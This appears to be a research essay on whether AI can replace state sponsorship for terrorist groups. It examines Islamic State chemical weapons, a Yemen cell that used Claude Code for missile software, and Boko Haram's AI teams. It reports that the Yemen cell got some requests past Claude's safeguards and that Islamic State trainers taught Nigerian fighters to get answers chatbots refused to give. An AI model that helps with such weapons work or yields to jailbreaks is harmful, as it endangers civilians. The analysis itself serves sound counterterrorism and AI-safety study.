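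His argument about AI is more worrying when combined with Harmouch's about havens. A group in al-Qaeda's position in 2001, with a protected site and a few trained people, would have had the most to gain from a capable model, because it could have tested the advice and asked follow-up questions. It would also have taken a new risk, because the company running the model might have noticed those questions at a time when the CIA was missing the programme altogether. Running an open-weight model on a computer in Kandahar would have removed that risk.

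## The Islamic State, a group that governed territory

The Islamic State ruled parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017. Al-Qaeda had lived in Afghanistan as the Taliban's guest, but the Islamic State collected taxes, ran government departments and seized laboratories in territory it controlled. No state is known to have given it weapons expertise, so it came closer than any other group to providing for itself what a state sponsor would. It made chemical weapons and used them dozens of times, but they killed very few people.

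### What governing provided

At its height the group had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City. Some 40,000 foreigners came to join it, though many presumably soon died or left. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, which had a university, factories and stores of industrial chemicals.

UNITAD, a United Nations team that gathered evidence of the Islamic State's crimes in Iraq, traced how Mosul became a weapons centre. According to its *Eighth report of the Special Adviser and Head* (2022), the group seized the University of Mosul's laboratories and equipment and set teams of scientists to work on chemical weapons. Internal documents that UNITAD examined show that the group had planned the university's role in advance.

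One Islamic State committee oversaw all of the group's weapons production, with a budget of more than $1 million a month, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. How much of that went to chemical weapons is unknown. Payroll records listed more than 1,000 people in weapons production. Hundreds of people worked on chemical weapons, about as many as worked in Saddam Hussein's biological programme. The group advertised for scientists and drew recruits from as far away as the United States.

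Governing also gave the group employees who did not share its aims. Suleiman al-Afari, an Iraqi government scientist, kept going to his office after Mosul fell because his salary had stopped and government jobs "are hard to get". The group's administrators eventually arrived and assigned him to organise supplies for its chemical weapons work. *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons* (Field, 2019) summarises the Washington Post interview in which he gave this account. Al-Afari was on death row at the time, so he had good reason to describe himself as a reluctant official. But his story is plausible, and a group that has to recruit in secret could not have got him this way; Aum Shinrikyo, for example, did not dare to ask its own members who was qualified.

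The group does not seem to have taken its mustard agent, a blistering chemical, from a state's arsenal. The OPCW (2024), the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, investigated a September 2015 attack on the Syrian town of Marea. Its chemists found that the agent did not match what either Syria or Saddam's Iraq had produced, and judged it extremely unlikely to have come from a state stockpile. The group had captured Iraq's old chemical weapons complex in 2014, but an Iraqi minister said it had not entered the two sealed bunkers there.

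### The chemical attacks

The group inherited its interest in chemical weapons from the network of its founding figure, the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. Some of his followers experimented with toxins at a camp in Afghanistan in about 1999. His network became al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off about 20 vehicle bombs containing chlorine between October 2006 and June 2007. One attack exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas. But Strack (2017) explains in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* that the explosions caused the deaths and the chlorine did not make the bombs deadlier.

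Several things may have ended that campaign. Strack mentions the arrest of a key leader. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018) suggest in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* that the group ran short of chlorine after the Iraqi government apparently suspended shipments, or that American reinforcements and a revolt by Sunni tribes left it less room to operate.

The Islamic State began using captured industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine, in 2014. From the summer of 2015 it also used mustard agent that it had made itself, although of low quality. By Strack's count, attacks peaked at eight in April 2016 and stopped when the group lost Mosul in the summer of 2017. Estimates of the total differ widely:

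| | Area | Attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strack | Iraq and Syria | At least 76 | Local news and social media, often unverified |
| Binder and colleagues | Iraq and Syria | Possibly 37 | Open sources, most of which they considered weak |
| UNITAD | Iraq only | At least 13, with 35 more unconfirmed | Internal records, witnesses, medical files |

These figures cover different areas and apply different standards of proof, so they conflict less than they appear to. UNITAD's briefing to diplomats presented 12 of the 13 attacks as established, but its factsheet, *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, says only that the group "may have" carried them out. The thirteenth, an attack on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, is much better documented.

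Two children died from the mustard attack on Taza Khurmatu, and thousands of people sought treatment. Binder and colleagues could confirm only one other death from mustard agent, that of a child in Marea. The Orlando gunman, whom the group had inspired, killed far more people than these three.

If injuries count, the Taza Khurmatu attack may qualify as mass harm, and the Tokyo subway attack probably does, though not everyone who seeks treatment is seriously hurt. Residents of Taza Khurmatu have since reported cancers and miscarriages, but UNITAD's reports do not establish that the attack there caused them.

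The death toll was low even though the group tried to kill many people. Its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, personally ordered the attack on Taza Khurmatu "with the purpose of causing as many casualties as possible", according to UNITAD's briefing. His government paid bonuses to soldiers who used chemical weapons, and UNITAD's *Ninth report of the Special Adviser and Head* (2022) cites payments to the families of men who died using them. Fear of retaliation did not deter the group, because it was already at war with most of its neighbours and under attack by an American-led coalition.

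### Two views of the programme

UNITAD's team leader called the programme the "most sophisticated" that any non-state group had developed. Strack was much less impressed. He accepted that the group had at least one dedicated technical team and was the first non-state actor to make a banned agent and deliver it by projectile. But he thought others had overstated the importance of its former Iraqi weapons staff. None of those the coalition reportedly killed or captured were confirmed to have held senior posts under Saddam, and he inferred from the group's results that they had been fairly junior.

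Much of this disagreement arises because UNITAD and Strack assessed different aspects of the programme. UNITAD had the payroll records, orders and correspondence, which show a large and well-run bureaucracy, and it had reason to concentrate on the chain of command because it was preparing cases against the people in charge. Strack, writing in 2017 without those records, judged the programme mainly by its weapons. The Islamic State developed at least eight toxic substances, tested some of them on prisoners and looked into anthrax, but there is no public evidence that it made a nerve agent, as the much smaller Aum had. UNITAD has also found no evidence that the group used biological agents in an attack.

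Whether the leadership really wanted the programme is also in dispute. Binder and colleagues searched more than 80 issues of the group's magazines and newsletters and found no mention of chemical weapons in issues published around the time of 16 incidents, although the group used the same publications to boast about drones and minor skirmishes. The researchers inferred that the leaders' support was half-hearted and that the programme might have been a pet project of a few members.

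This is hard to accept because internal records that UNITAD later obtained show that al-Baghdadi had authorised the weapons and approved the bonuses. The silence is still odd, though the leaders may have feared that supporters would be disgusted, or thought the results too poor to advertise. Fighters may also have needed persuading. In July 2016, three months after attacks peaked, the group's executive council sent a letter offering ten silver coins for using a chemical weapon.

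### Why the resources produced so little

A group that governs openly is easy to find. American special forces captured al-Afari in February 2016 and questioned him for about a month. He named key staff and the places where they made and stored chemical agents, and coalition aircraft then bombed several of those sites. The group had already hidden laboratories in residential districts and turned schools and private houses into workshops, which made the work harder. Al-Afari said that shortly before his capture he had visited a car repair shop where poorly trained people were making chemical weapons with inadequate equipment.

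The programme also depended heavily on Mosul. Iraqi forces cut the city off from the rest of the group's territory in late 2016, and 11 of the 13 attacks that Strack recorded for 2017 took place inside it. None followed in the three months after Mosul fell, even though the group was fighting for Raqqa, its main city in Syria. Strack concluded that the group had not set up production anywhere else. American officials believed in May 2017 that the group was assembling a new chemical weapons cell near the Syrian border, but by October Strack had seen no attacks from it.

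The Islamic State had only three years to build a weapons programme, and it was at war. Even Vector, in peacetime, had needed longer than that just to learn the work. The Islamic State weapons committee's engineers also had the more urgent job of keeping an army supplied on several fronts.

Simpler weapons often served the group better than chemical weapons. In early 2017 it began regularly using small commercial drones to drop explosives on enemy troops. Strack found that the drones forced soldiers to take cover, much as chemical attacks did, but were cheaper and did not need specialists, who were scarce and whom the coalition was hunting. Neither weapon killed more people than ordinary mortars and rockets. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, cite research that credits the Islamic State with considerable technical skill in building its drone programme without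 a state sponsor.

The group's followers abroad made similar choices. Most used knives, vehicles or guns. Strack thinks this is partly because many of them wanted to die fighting the police, which wouldn't happen if they poisoned people anonymously.

### Did the coalition stop it in time?

The programme's modest results may be due more to the bombing than to the group's own limitations. In January 2015 an American air strike killed Salih al-Sabawi, known as Abu Malik, an engineer who had worked in Saddam's chemical weapons programme. The weapons specialist Gregory Koblentz, in remarks republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said the threat would have been "much higher" if al-Sabawi had lived. American intelligence sources claimed in Arab News' *Drone strike foiled Daesh chemical plot against Europe* that his death had prevented chemical attacks in Western Europe.

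The claim about Europe relies on anonymous officials describing what the group intended, which doesn't show that it had the means to attack Paris or London. At the time, the Pentagon said only that the loss would "temporarily degrade and disrupt" the group, according to DW's *'Islamic State' chemical arms expert killed* (2015). That forecast was about right, because mustard agent first appeared on the battlefield about six months later. The OPCW also found that the programme's main driver had taken over from a cousin who had died, so the group could replace at least some of its leaders.

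There is little sign that the weapons were improving when the programme ended. Binder and colleagues saw no real progress in how the group delivered them, whereas its predecessor had improved noticeably within a few months. The quality of the staff was falling by early 2016. But the air campaign could have caused both, as people who think the programme was cut short would expect. The bombing very probably kept the programme small. With more time, the group might have produced more and better mustard agent, but no public evidence supports the claim that it was close to something far deadlier.

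### Territory as a substitute for a sponsor

Territory gave the Islamic State scientists, buildings, money and chemicals, most of what a sponsor could have provided. But the scientists and buildings were in places its enemies could bomb. A sponsor can keep its factories in its own country, where an enemy has to risk war with a government to destroy them. When the Houthis came under heavy bombing, Iran could send them new parts, but nobody was resupplying the Islamic State in Mosul.

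The deaths of skilled people did lasting damage to the group. Broekaert and Clarke describe how its car bombs became deadlier through years of trial and error, then declined in quality towards the end of the battle for Mosul because so many of its engineers had been killed. An AI model could have reduced that loss a little by keeping the written part of their knowledge available and answering questions from the untrained workers in the car repair shop. But the engineers' practical skill would still have been lost, and the shop would have been just as vulnerable to bombing.

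A failed plot in Australia shows what the group could pass on to people outside its territory. In 2017, after two brothers in Sydney failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, an Islamic State controller in Syria sent them instructions for a device to release toxic gas. The group had shipped them explosives for the bomb, but for the gas they had only online advice and some chemicals bought locally. Police arrested them when they were reportedly still far from a working device. One case proves little, and the brothers might have got further if they had not been arrested. But they were in much the same position as a beginner using a chatbot, because their advice came as text and they had no expert with them.

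Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over some of the work of such controllers. They found the group's supporters discussing this on its chat server, where one user recommended running a model on one's own computer because AI companies "may report you to the feds". They found little evidence that anyone had acted on these ideas, but members of the group have since trained Boko Haram fighters in Nigeria to use AI.

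## The Yemen weapons cell that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes how members of a cell in northern Yemen used the company's model Claude to help develop missiles. Islamic State supporters, by contrast, had mostly just talked about using chatbots.

The weapons were conventional, so the case is only indirect evidence about mass harm. It is much better evidence about sponsorship, because the cell worked in territory controlled by the Houthis, whom Iran has armed for years.

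### What Anthropic reported

The cell was working on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles. One version in that family included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Harisi (2026), in *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software*, pointed out that normally only the world's most advanced military powers have that technology. The cell planned a glide vehicle, but there is no public sign that it built one.

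Claude did the work of software engineers. The cell used Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests programs, to develop the software that steers a missile. Its members ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the first one's work. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating to a small team. The members set the goals and did all the physical work.

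The cell also test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic knows this because the cell returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic does not say whether Claude found the fault, and it has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

The company calls the Yemen cell's effort "sustained" but gives no dates for it, although it does say that a Russian drone team in the same report began work in mid-May 2026. The only known timing is that the company stopped the cell's activity between December 2025 and August 2026, the period the report covers.

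Anthropic does not name the model the cell used either. The misuse across the whole report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none of the weapons cases involved Fable or Mythos, two other lines of Claude models. Whether the cell used Sonnet or Opus could have mattered a great deal, if the two differ as much at rocket engineering as they do at programming simulated drones. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested several models on writing flight software for a simulated drone. Opus 5's drone hit the target in 20% of 540 simulated launches and Sonnet 5's in 0.7%.

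The company found the cell through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It doesn't say what prompted the investigations or how long the cell had been active by then. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

Nearly everything public about the cell comes from Anthropic's account of its own customers. The press added reactions and opinions about who the customers were, but no independent confirmation. Anthropic has the conversations, which are better evidence than anyone else has offered. It probably didn't invent a story in which its product helped to build missiles, though it does have an interest in looking vigilant. A bigger weakness is that the conversations show only what people typed. The cell may have exaggerated its plans or done important work that it never mentioned to Claude. Anthropic concedes that it had a limited view of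 the overall programme.

### Who the cell was

Anthropic does not name the Houthis, but journalists did, with varying confidence. CNN said the report appeared to point to them, while an Agence France-Presse story published by Naharnet, *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026), called their involvement likely. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* considered the context clear enough to identify them. The headline on Harisi's article went furthest, stating as fact that "Yemeni rebels" had used the software to "design and build" guided weapons, though Anthropic's evidence supports "design" much better than "build".

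The Houthis were probably involved. They run the area and are at war, so it is hard to see how anyone could develop and fire a rocket there without at least their permission. But even if they permitted the work, the cell may not have been Houthi. It could have been a Houthi military unit, a group of contractors, or Iranian or Hizballah advisers working with local engineers. If Iranian advisers were giving Claude its instructions, the sponsor itself was using Claude, and the case is not evidence that a group can manage without a sponsor.

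Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, rejected the story. He said it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop military capabilities, and that Houthi forces had built up their own modern production technology during the war with Saudi Arabia (El Deeb, 2026, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*).

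Al-Assad did not quite deny that anyone in Houthi territory had used Claude. An engineer can consult a model without relying on it, and a model that writes software on request differs considerably from an open source. He also had an obvious reason to make the arsenal sound home-grown. The Houthis still depend heavily on Iran, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that even the weapons they assemble themselves require imported components at every level.

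But part of his answer fits the evidence. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons development cases used Claude to write software for hardware that they already understood and could already get, so the Yemen cell started with technical expertise and parts. It also worked where no police force would raid it, although foreign aircraft might bomb it. *Red Sea hall of mirrors*, a study by the conflict-tracking organisation ACLED, reports that the Houthis launched more than 520 attacks in about a year and a half. The cell was therefore surrounded by experience, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had nothing comparable to draw on.

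*AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), Akash Shah's analysis for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, assumes that the cell used Claude because it lacked trained engineers, which Shah considers a common weakness of non-state groups. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic says only that Claude did the work in place of human engineers. This doesn't establish a shortage, since many software firms with enough programmers also use Claude because it is quick.

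### Did Claude replace Iran's help?

Claude may have replaced help that Iran would otherwise have given, or added to help that Iran was still giving. Or it may have made little difference, because building and testing the hardware determined how fast the cell could progress.

Shah calls this the first public case on this scale in which a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial AI tool. Replacing engineers is not the same as replacing a sponsor, but it comes close if Iran would have supplied the engineers. Hizballah once had to wait for an Iranian technician to fix a drone, whereas the Yemen cell asked Claude its question within hours.

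The war on Iran that began in February could also have given the cell a motive to turn to a chatbot, if it could no longer count on Iran. The Stimson Center reported that by late March the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, where the Houthis' main smuggling route begins, was under sustained bombardment. Yemeni government forces stopped three vessels in less than 20 days, and the third was carrying only copper wire and medicines.

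This explanation lacks dates. If the cell began work before the war, a wartime shortage cannot explain why it started. The war also mainly threatened shipments of parts, which Claude can't provide, whereas Iranian engineers can give advice by phone. There is no public evidence that the cell asked Iran for help and didn't get it.

Shah sees a wider pattern because a freelance team in Russia also used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. But that team claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this, but if it is true, the team is a poor example of people managing without a state. The two cases are also not a random sample, since Anthropic chose to publish the most notable ones it had found.

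The view that Claude added to Iran's help, rather than replacing it, requires fewer assumptions. The Houthis could go on assembling Iranian missile kits while some of their people used Claude to help design weapons of their own. They would have good reason to want both, since Iran would have less say over how they used a weapon they had designed themselves.

On this view, Iran's restraint would weaken gradually, starting with what the group could already almost do by itself. It would be more serious if the group built a weapon that Iran would have withheld altogether, but this case offers no clear example. A 2,000-km missile is a poor example, because Iran has already shared a medium-range ballistic missile with the Houthis. The glide vehicle is a better one, but nobody outside Iran's government knows whether Iran would have refused to share it, and the cell does not seem to have got far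 with it.

The failed test is the first reason to think that Claude made little difference. Anthropic's researchers write that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware" for engineering that has to work on a battlefield. They expect access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now". Faster programming cannot speed up the delivery of parts or make it safer to launch a rocket in a country under air attack.

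A simple formula shows how much this matters. If software takes up a share s of a project's time, and AI makes the software work k times faster, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − s) + s / k

Suppose software is a fifth of the project and AI makes that part five times faster. The project then takes 84% as long as before, which saves about two months in a year. If software is three-fifths of the project, the same AI cuts the time almost in half. Neither software's share of the project nor the AI speedup is public for the Yemen cell, so we can't tell which example is closer to the truth. If software was a small share, Claude could have done an impressive amount of work and still have shortened the project only slightly.

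The formula also omits the effect of software on testing. A team that catches its mistakes in a simulation may need fewer launches, so better software could speed up the slow part of the project too. One failed launch also doesn't prove much, since even Livermore's first two bomb tests fizzled. The cell went back to Claude after the failure, which suggests that its members found the model useful, although they could have been wrong about how much it helped.

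On the public evidence, Claude most plausibly added to what the Houthis already had from Iran and from their own experience, though how much is unknown and it may have been very little. The claim that Claude replaced Iran is the weakest of the three. Even if it were true, the cell was working in territory held by a movement that Iran had armed for years, so the case could only show that a sponsored group did without one part of its sponsor's help, not that a group without any sponsor would have got as far.

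### Evidence that would settle it

The three readings lead to different expectations about facts that somebody may already know or could find out.

| Evidence | If Claude replaced Iran's help | If Claude added to it | If Claude made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cell started using Claude | After Iranian help dried up | At any time | At any time |
| Iranian engineers' part in the three programmes | None, or they had left | They worked alongside the cell | Either |
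| Progress after the ban | It stops or nearly stops | It slows | It continues at much the same pace |
| Software in captured or wrecked weapons | The cell's own, where Iran's used to be | A mixture | Mostly Iran's |

Anthropic could fill in the first row because it knows when the cell's accounts were active. It could also say whether members ever mentioned foreign advisers. Publishing the dates would reveal little sensitive information and would show whether the wartime explanation is possible.

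Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know about Iranian engineers, but their knowledge of the Houthi arsenal has been incomplete. The War Zone's *Houthi Weapons Arsenal Remains A Mystery To The U.S* (2025) reports that a senior American defence official could not say how many weapons the Houthis had or where all of them came from. Nobody can work out what Claude added without knowing what Iran was already providing.

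Public research is strongest on hardware. The Century Foundation's researchers built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures of shipments bound for the Houthis. Such a database is very good for tracing where parts came from, but it can easily miss software and advice, which can travel online and leave nothing for a coastguard to seize. Investigators who recover a guided rocket from northern Yemen will need to examine its code as well as the labels on its parts.

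The cell's progress after the ban would be the most direct test, but also the hardest to interpret. If progress slowed, the cause could instead be air strikes, the naval blockade or the death of a single good engineer. If progress continued, the cell might have moved to another model.

### What banning the accounts did

Anthropic banned every account it could link to the cell and passed on information to governments and other companies. It says that in its weapons cases, such bans "shut down the whole operation". That may be true of the cell's work on Claude, but the company also has evidence that the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude. The members presumably also kept the code Claude had written for them. They lost Claude's help with writing more code and explaining what went wrong.

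A sponsor can withdraw its support more easily than an AI company can, because the Houthis need a new missile kit for every launch. Anyone with a copy of a piece of software can use it on every rocket they build. A company can stop answering questions, but it can't take back the help it has already given, so the timing of a ban matters a great deal. In Yemen, the ban came after the cell had finished its toolkit. It must also have come after a test launch, because the members asked Claude about the launch.

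Other cases in the report show the same limit. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The company closed his account, but the system kept working because it ran on the customer's own computers with a local model. Bans don't always keep people out either. One operator who resold Claude access to virologists regained access within days of losing it.

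A group that does lose access can turn to an open-weight model. A Chinese researcher in the same report was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. How much a group would lose by switching depends on what it had been using. In Anthropic's drone tests, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit the target in 1.6% of launches, far below Opus 5. A cell that had relied on Opus 5 would therefore have lost most of its help, while one that had relied on Sonnet 5 might have lost nothing, since K3 did slightly better than Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't said which model the cell used, so we also can't tell how much the ban achieved. Any gap between Claude and open-weight models in September will protect the public less as open-weight models improve.

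The investigation may have been more useful than the ban. Governments or UN panels used to uncover weapons programmes like this one by studying captured hardware, often after somebody had used it. Anthropic could see the Yemen cell's plans while the rocket was still failing its test. It has since launched new filters to detect and block weapons work, which should catch some later attempts sooner. But if a banned group moves its work to its own computers, Anthropic can no longer see its plans. An intelligence agency might have kept watching for a while, but a company can hardly do that if it means continuing to write missile software for the group.

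## Boko Haram's use of AI

The best evidence about Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in north-eastern Nigeria, comes from Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge who interviewed former members. They described who taught them to use AI, who had access to it and what they used it for. Her study relies on their memories rather than records of their conversations with AI. In the Yemen case, Anthropic could read what the cell typed but knew little about the people typing.

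The conflict with Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), and only ISWAP belongs to the Islamic State's global network. There is no public evidence that a state arms either faction, so they are a better case than the Houthis for studying what AI adds to a group without a state sponsor.

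### What former members said

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members and published the results in July 2026. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). She told France 24 that they were possible because she had worked on the case for almost a decade, and that she still had to build a lot of trust (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026).

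The interviewees said the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest public summary of their accounts. Members consulted AI before, during and after attacks, using it to plan, make explosives more powerful, find faults in weapons and review what had gone wrong. None of this involved unconventional weapons, although some former members were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties.

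Members also asked AI to identify military equipment they had captured and to explain how to use and maintain it. This is the clearest case of AI providing help that a state sponsor would otherwise provide. A state that arms a group usually sends instructors too, as Iran did with Hizballah, but a group that captures weapons from an army gets none. AI gave Boko Haram some of the missing instruction, though the group still had to capture the weapons first.

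Both factions set up AI teams of between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to a commander or the team. This could garble a question, because a fighter with a faulty weapon had to describe the fault to someone who then described it to a chatbot. But the teams included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." These specialists could judge an answer far better than a beginner could, though they also had less to gain from it.

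### How far to trust the accounts

The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or claim that AI enabled any that were previously impossible. Interviewees claimed practical gains, but these are hard to attribute to AI alone. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI to attack with fewer men. He also said that 60 of the 200 fighters sent on an earlier attack had died, and commanders might have learned the same lesson from losses like that.

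Former members' accounts may be unreliable. A man trying to return to civilian life may prefer to say that foreigners and software made the bombs deadlier. He may also notice that a researcher is interested in AI and exaggerate how much it mattered. Since only selected people had access to AI, some interviewees were probably repeating what others had told them.

On the other hand, members of two factions that fight each other described similar teams and training, and they are unlikely to have coordinated their accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. The accounts are therefore fairly good evidence that the group organised itself to use AI, but much weaker evidence of how many more people it killed as a result.

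AI companies could check some of this against their records. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where companies and governments would share such information securely. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she called Juelich's interviews "not perfect" but potentially very valuable when combined with other intelligence.

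The testimony is also dated, because most of the AI use it describes took place in 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, but Juelich cites a November 2026 US government report whose investigators got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots. The models have also become much more capable, so a group that got past today's safeguards would probably get better advice than Boko Haram did.

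### The teachers

Boko Haram had outside help learning to use AI, which is the most important finding for the question of sponsorship. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a workshop that a former commander remembered from 2023 or 2024. Foreigners, whom the members called "the white guys", showed dozens of them how to use the leading chatbots. The commander had never seen OpenAI's logo before. Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters.

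Chow describes the trainers only as likely members of the Islamic State network, while ASIS International reports that the study found the Islamic State sent them. Besides teaching, the trainers supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and later helped when a chatbot refused to answer. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Islamic State Provided ISWAP With Satellite Links and Jailbreaking Training* that they also provided satellite links.

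Boko Haram's members took a course in using chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people have taught themselves to use. One reason they needed it is limited internet access. In their article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin note that only 13% of people in neighbouring Chad were online in 2025. Another reason is that the trainers taught members how to get answers that AI companies try to withhold. The companies' safeguards did not stop the group, but they made it more dependent on people who already knew how to get round them. Fighters without such contacts would presumably have got less from the same chatbots.

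The Islamic State did much of what a state sponsor does, providing knowledge, practice with an instructor, equipment and some money. ISWAP didn't need a haven because it had its own territory. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Islamic State restrained its students, as a state sponsor might, by limiting what they could ask. The rules on access came from Boko Haram's own leaders, who wanted to keep control of the tools. The victim of an attack would also have less to threaten than if the sponsor were a state, because the Islamic State lost its cities in 2017 and has no capital or economy left to bomb.

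The Islamic State was also a poor sponsor in other ways, because it had little to pass on beyond skill with products that anyone can buy. Its engineers had once made mustard agent in Mosul, but there is no public evidence that its trainers taught anyone in Nigeria to make chemical weapons.

The Islamic State could not have kept AI out of Nigeria by refusing to help, because JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts. Teams in both Boko Haram factions now train their own commanders, so they need outsiders less, although contacts linked to the Islamic State still helped them with accounts and payments.

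Juelich judges that similar training has probably reached other branches of the Islamic State, because the organisation shares technical skills across its network. This is plausible, since weapons and drone skills have long spread the same way, but it is an inference from how the network works. The Islamic State has also been wary of AI. In April 2025, one of its media arms published a guide warning supporters about privacy and security, according to BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools*.

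### Attackers who had only a chatbot

People who plan attacks alone have no trainers or AI team, so their cases are better evidence of what a chatbot contributes on its own. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a review by ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague, identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

For comparison, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025. About half of them failed or were foiled, and the rest killed six people in all. The two counts cover different places and periods, but together they suggest AI featured in only a minority of known plots. The true share could be higher, because investigators don't always find or publish a suspect's chats.

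What the AI contributed varies a great deal between the best-known cases:

- **Windsor, 2021.** Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. It gave him someone to confide in, and he hardly needed technical help.
- **New Orleans, January 2025.** A man killed 14 people on Bourbon Street. He had used smart glasses with built-in AI, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). The glasses also have a camera, so the AI in them may have contributed nothing.
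- **Las Vegas, January 2025.** A serving American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel on the same day. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He was the only person who died.
- **Delhi, November 2025.** McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort. This was a group, not a lone attacker. The charge sheet reportedly says that the main suspect learned from YouTube as well, so nobody can say how much the chatbot added.
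- **Montreal, August 2026.** Police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI. They have not said how.

It is unclear whether any of these attackers would have failed, or killed fewer people, without AI. They seem to have used the chatbots mostly in place of a search engine or a friend.

*Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. This increase alone doesn't show that AI is making plotters more dangerous. Chatbot use also grew among the general public, so more plots would involve chatbots even if their advice were useless.

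### The preference for proven tools

Attackers mostly use AI for familiar kinds of violence, and sceptics have a good explanation. Byman and Subrahmanian argue in their CSIS brief that terrorist groups are conservative because a new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade, because they work well enough. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent rather than to produce many highly sophisticated attacks.

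Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reach a similar view by asking what a tool can do, how easily terrorists can get it and what effect it has. They conclude that AI mainly makes existing activities more efficient. They also thought jihadists had been slow to adopt it, perhaps because their movements respect religious authority and would not accept an algorithm in its place. Their Combating Terrorism Center article cites an unpublished 2026 paper by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and suggested they had no operational need for it.

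Juelich's study, which appeared about two months later, contradicts them on that point. "God has helped us, and so will AI," one former commander told her. But the study supports their main argument, because Boko Haram used AI to get better at what it already did. Their theory gives good reason to expect armed groups to adopt chatbots, because chatbots are cheap, easy to get and easy to use.

Slow adoption can also end quickly. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that in 2007 he and his West Point colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media. Three years later, the group was adopting it in earnest. Fishman, whose company sells safety services to AI developers, thinks AI could make both catastrophic attacks and small, targeted ones easier, and that the smaller ones get too little attention. He argues that terrorists can often manage with weaker,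 freely available models because they tolerate mistakes that an army would not.

If AI made unconventional weapons much more likely to succeed, armed groups' preference for methods that work would no longer keep them from using such weapons. The Boko Haram interviews don't show that AI has had this effect.

### Ordinary violence and mass harm

Small improvements in a group's ordinary attacks can lead to many more deaths. The conflict with Boko Haram has killed roughly 2,000 people a year on average since the early 2000s, counting deaths caused by all sides. If better planning and deadlier bombs raised that by 5%, about 100 more people would die each year. That is twice as many as the Orlando gunman killed, and it could happen without any single attack that counted as mass harm. Byman and Subrahmanian similarly argue in their CSIS brief that modest gains matter most where a capable group already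 attacks often.

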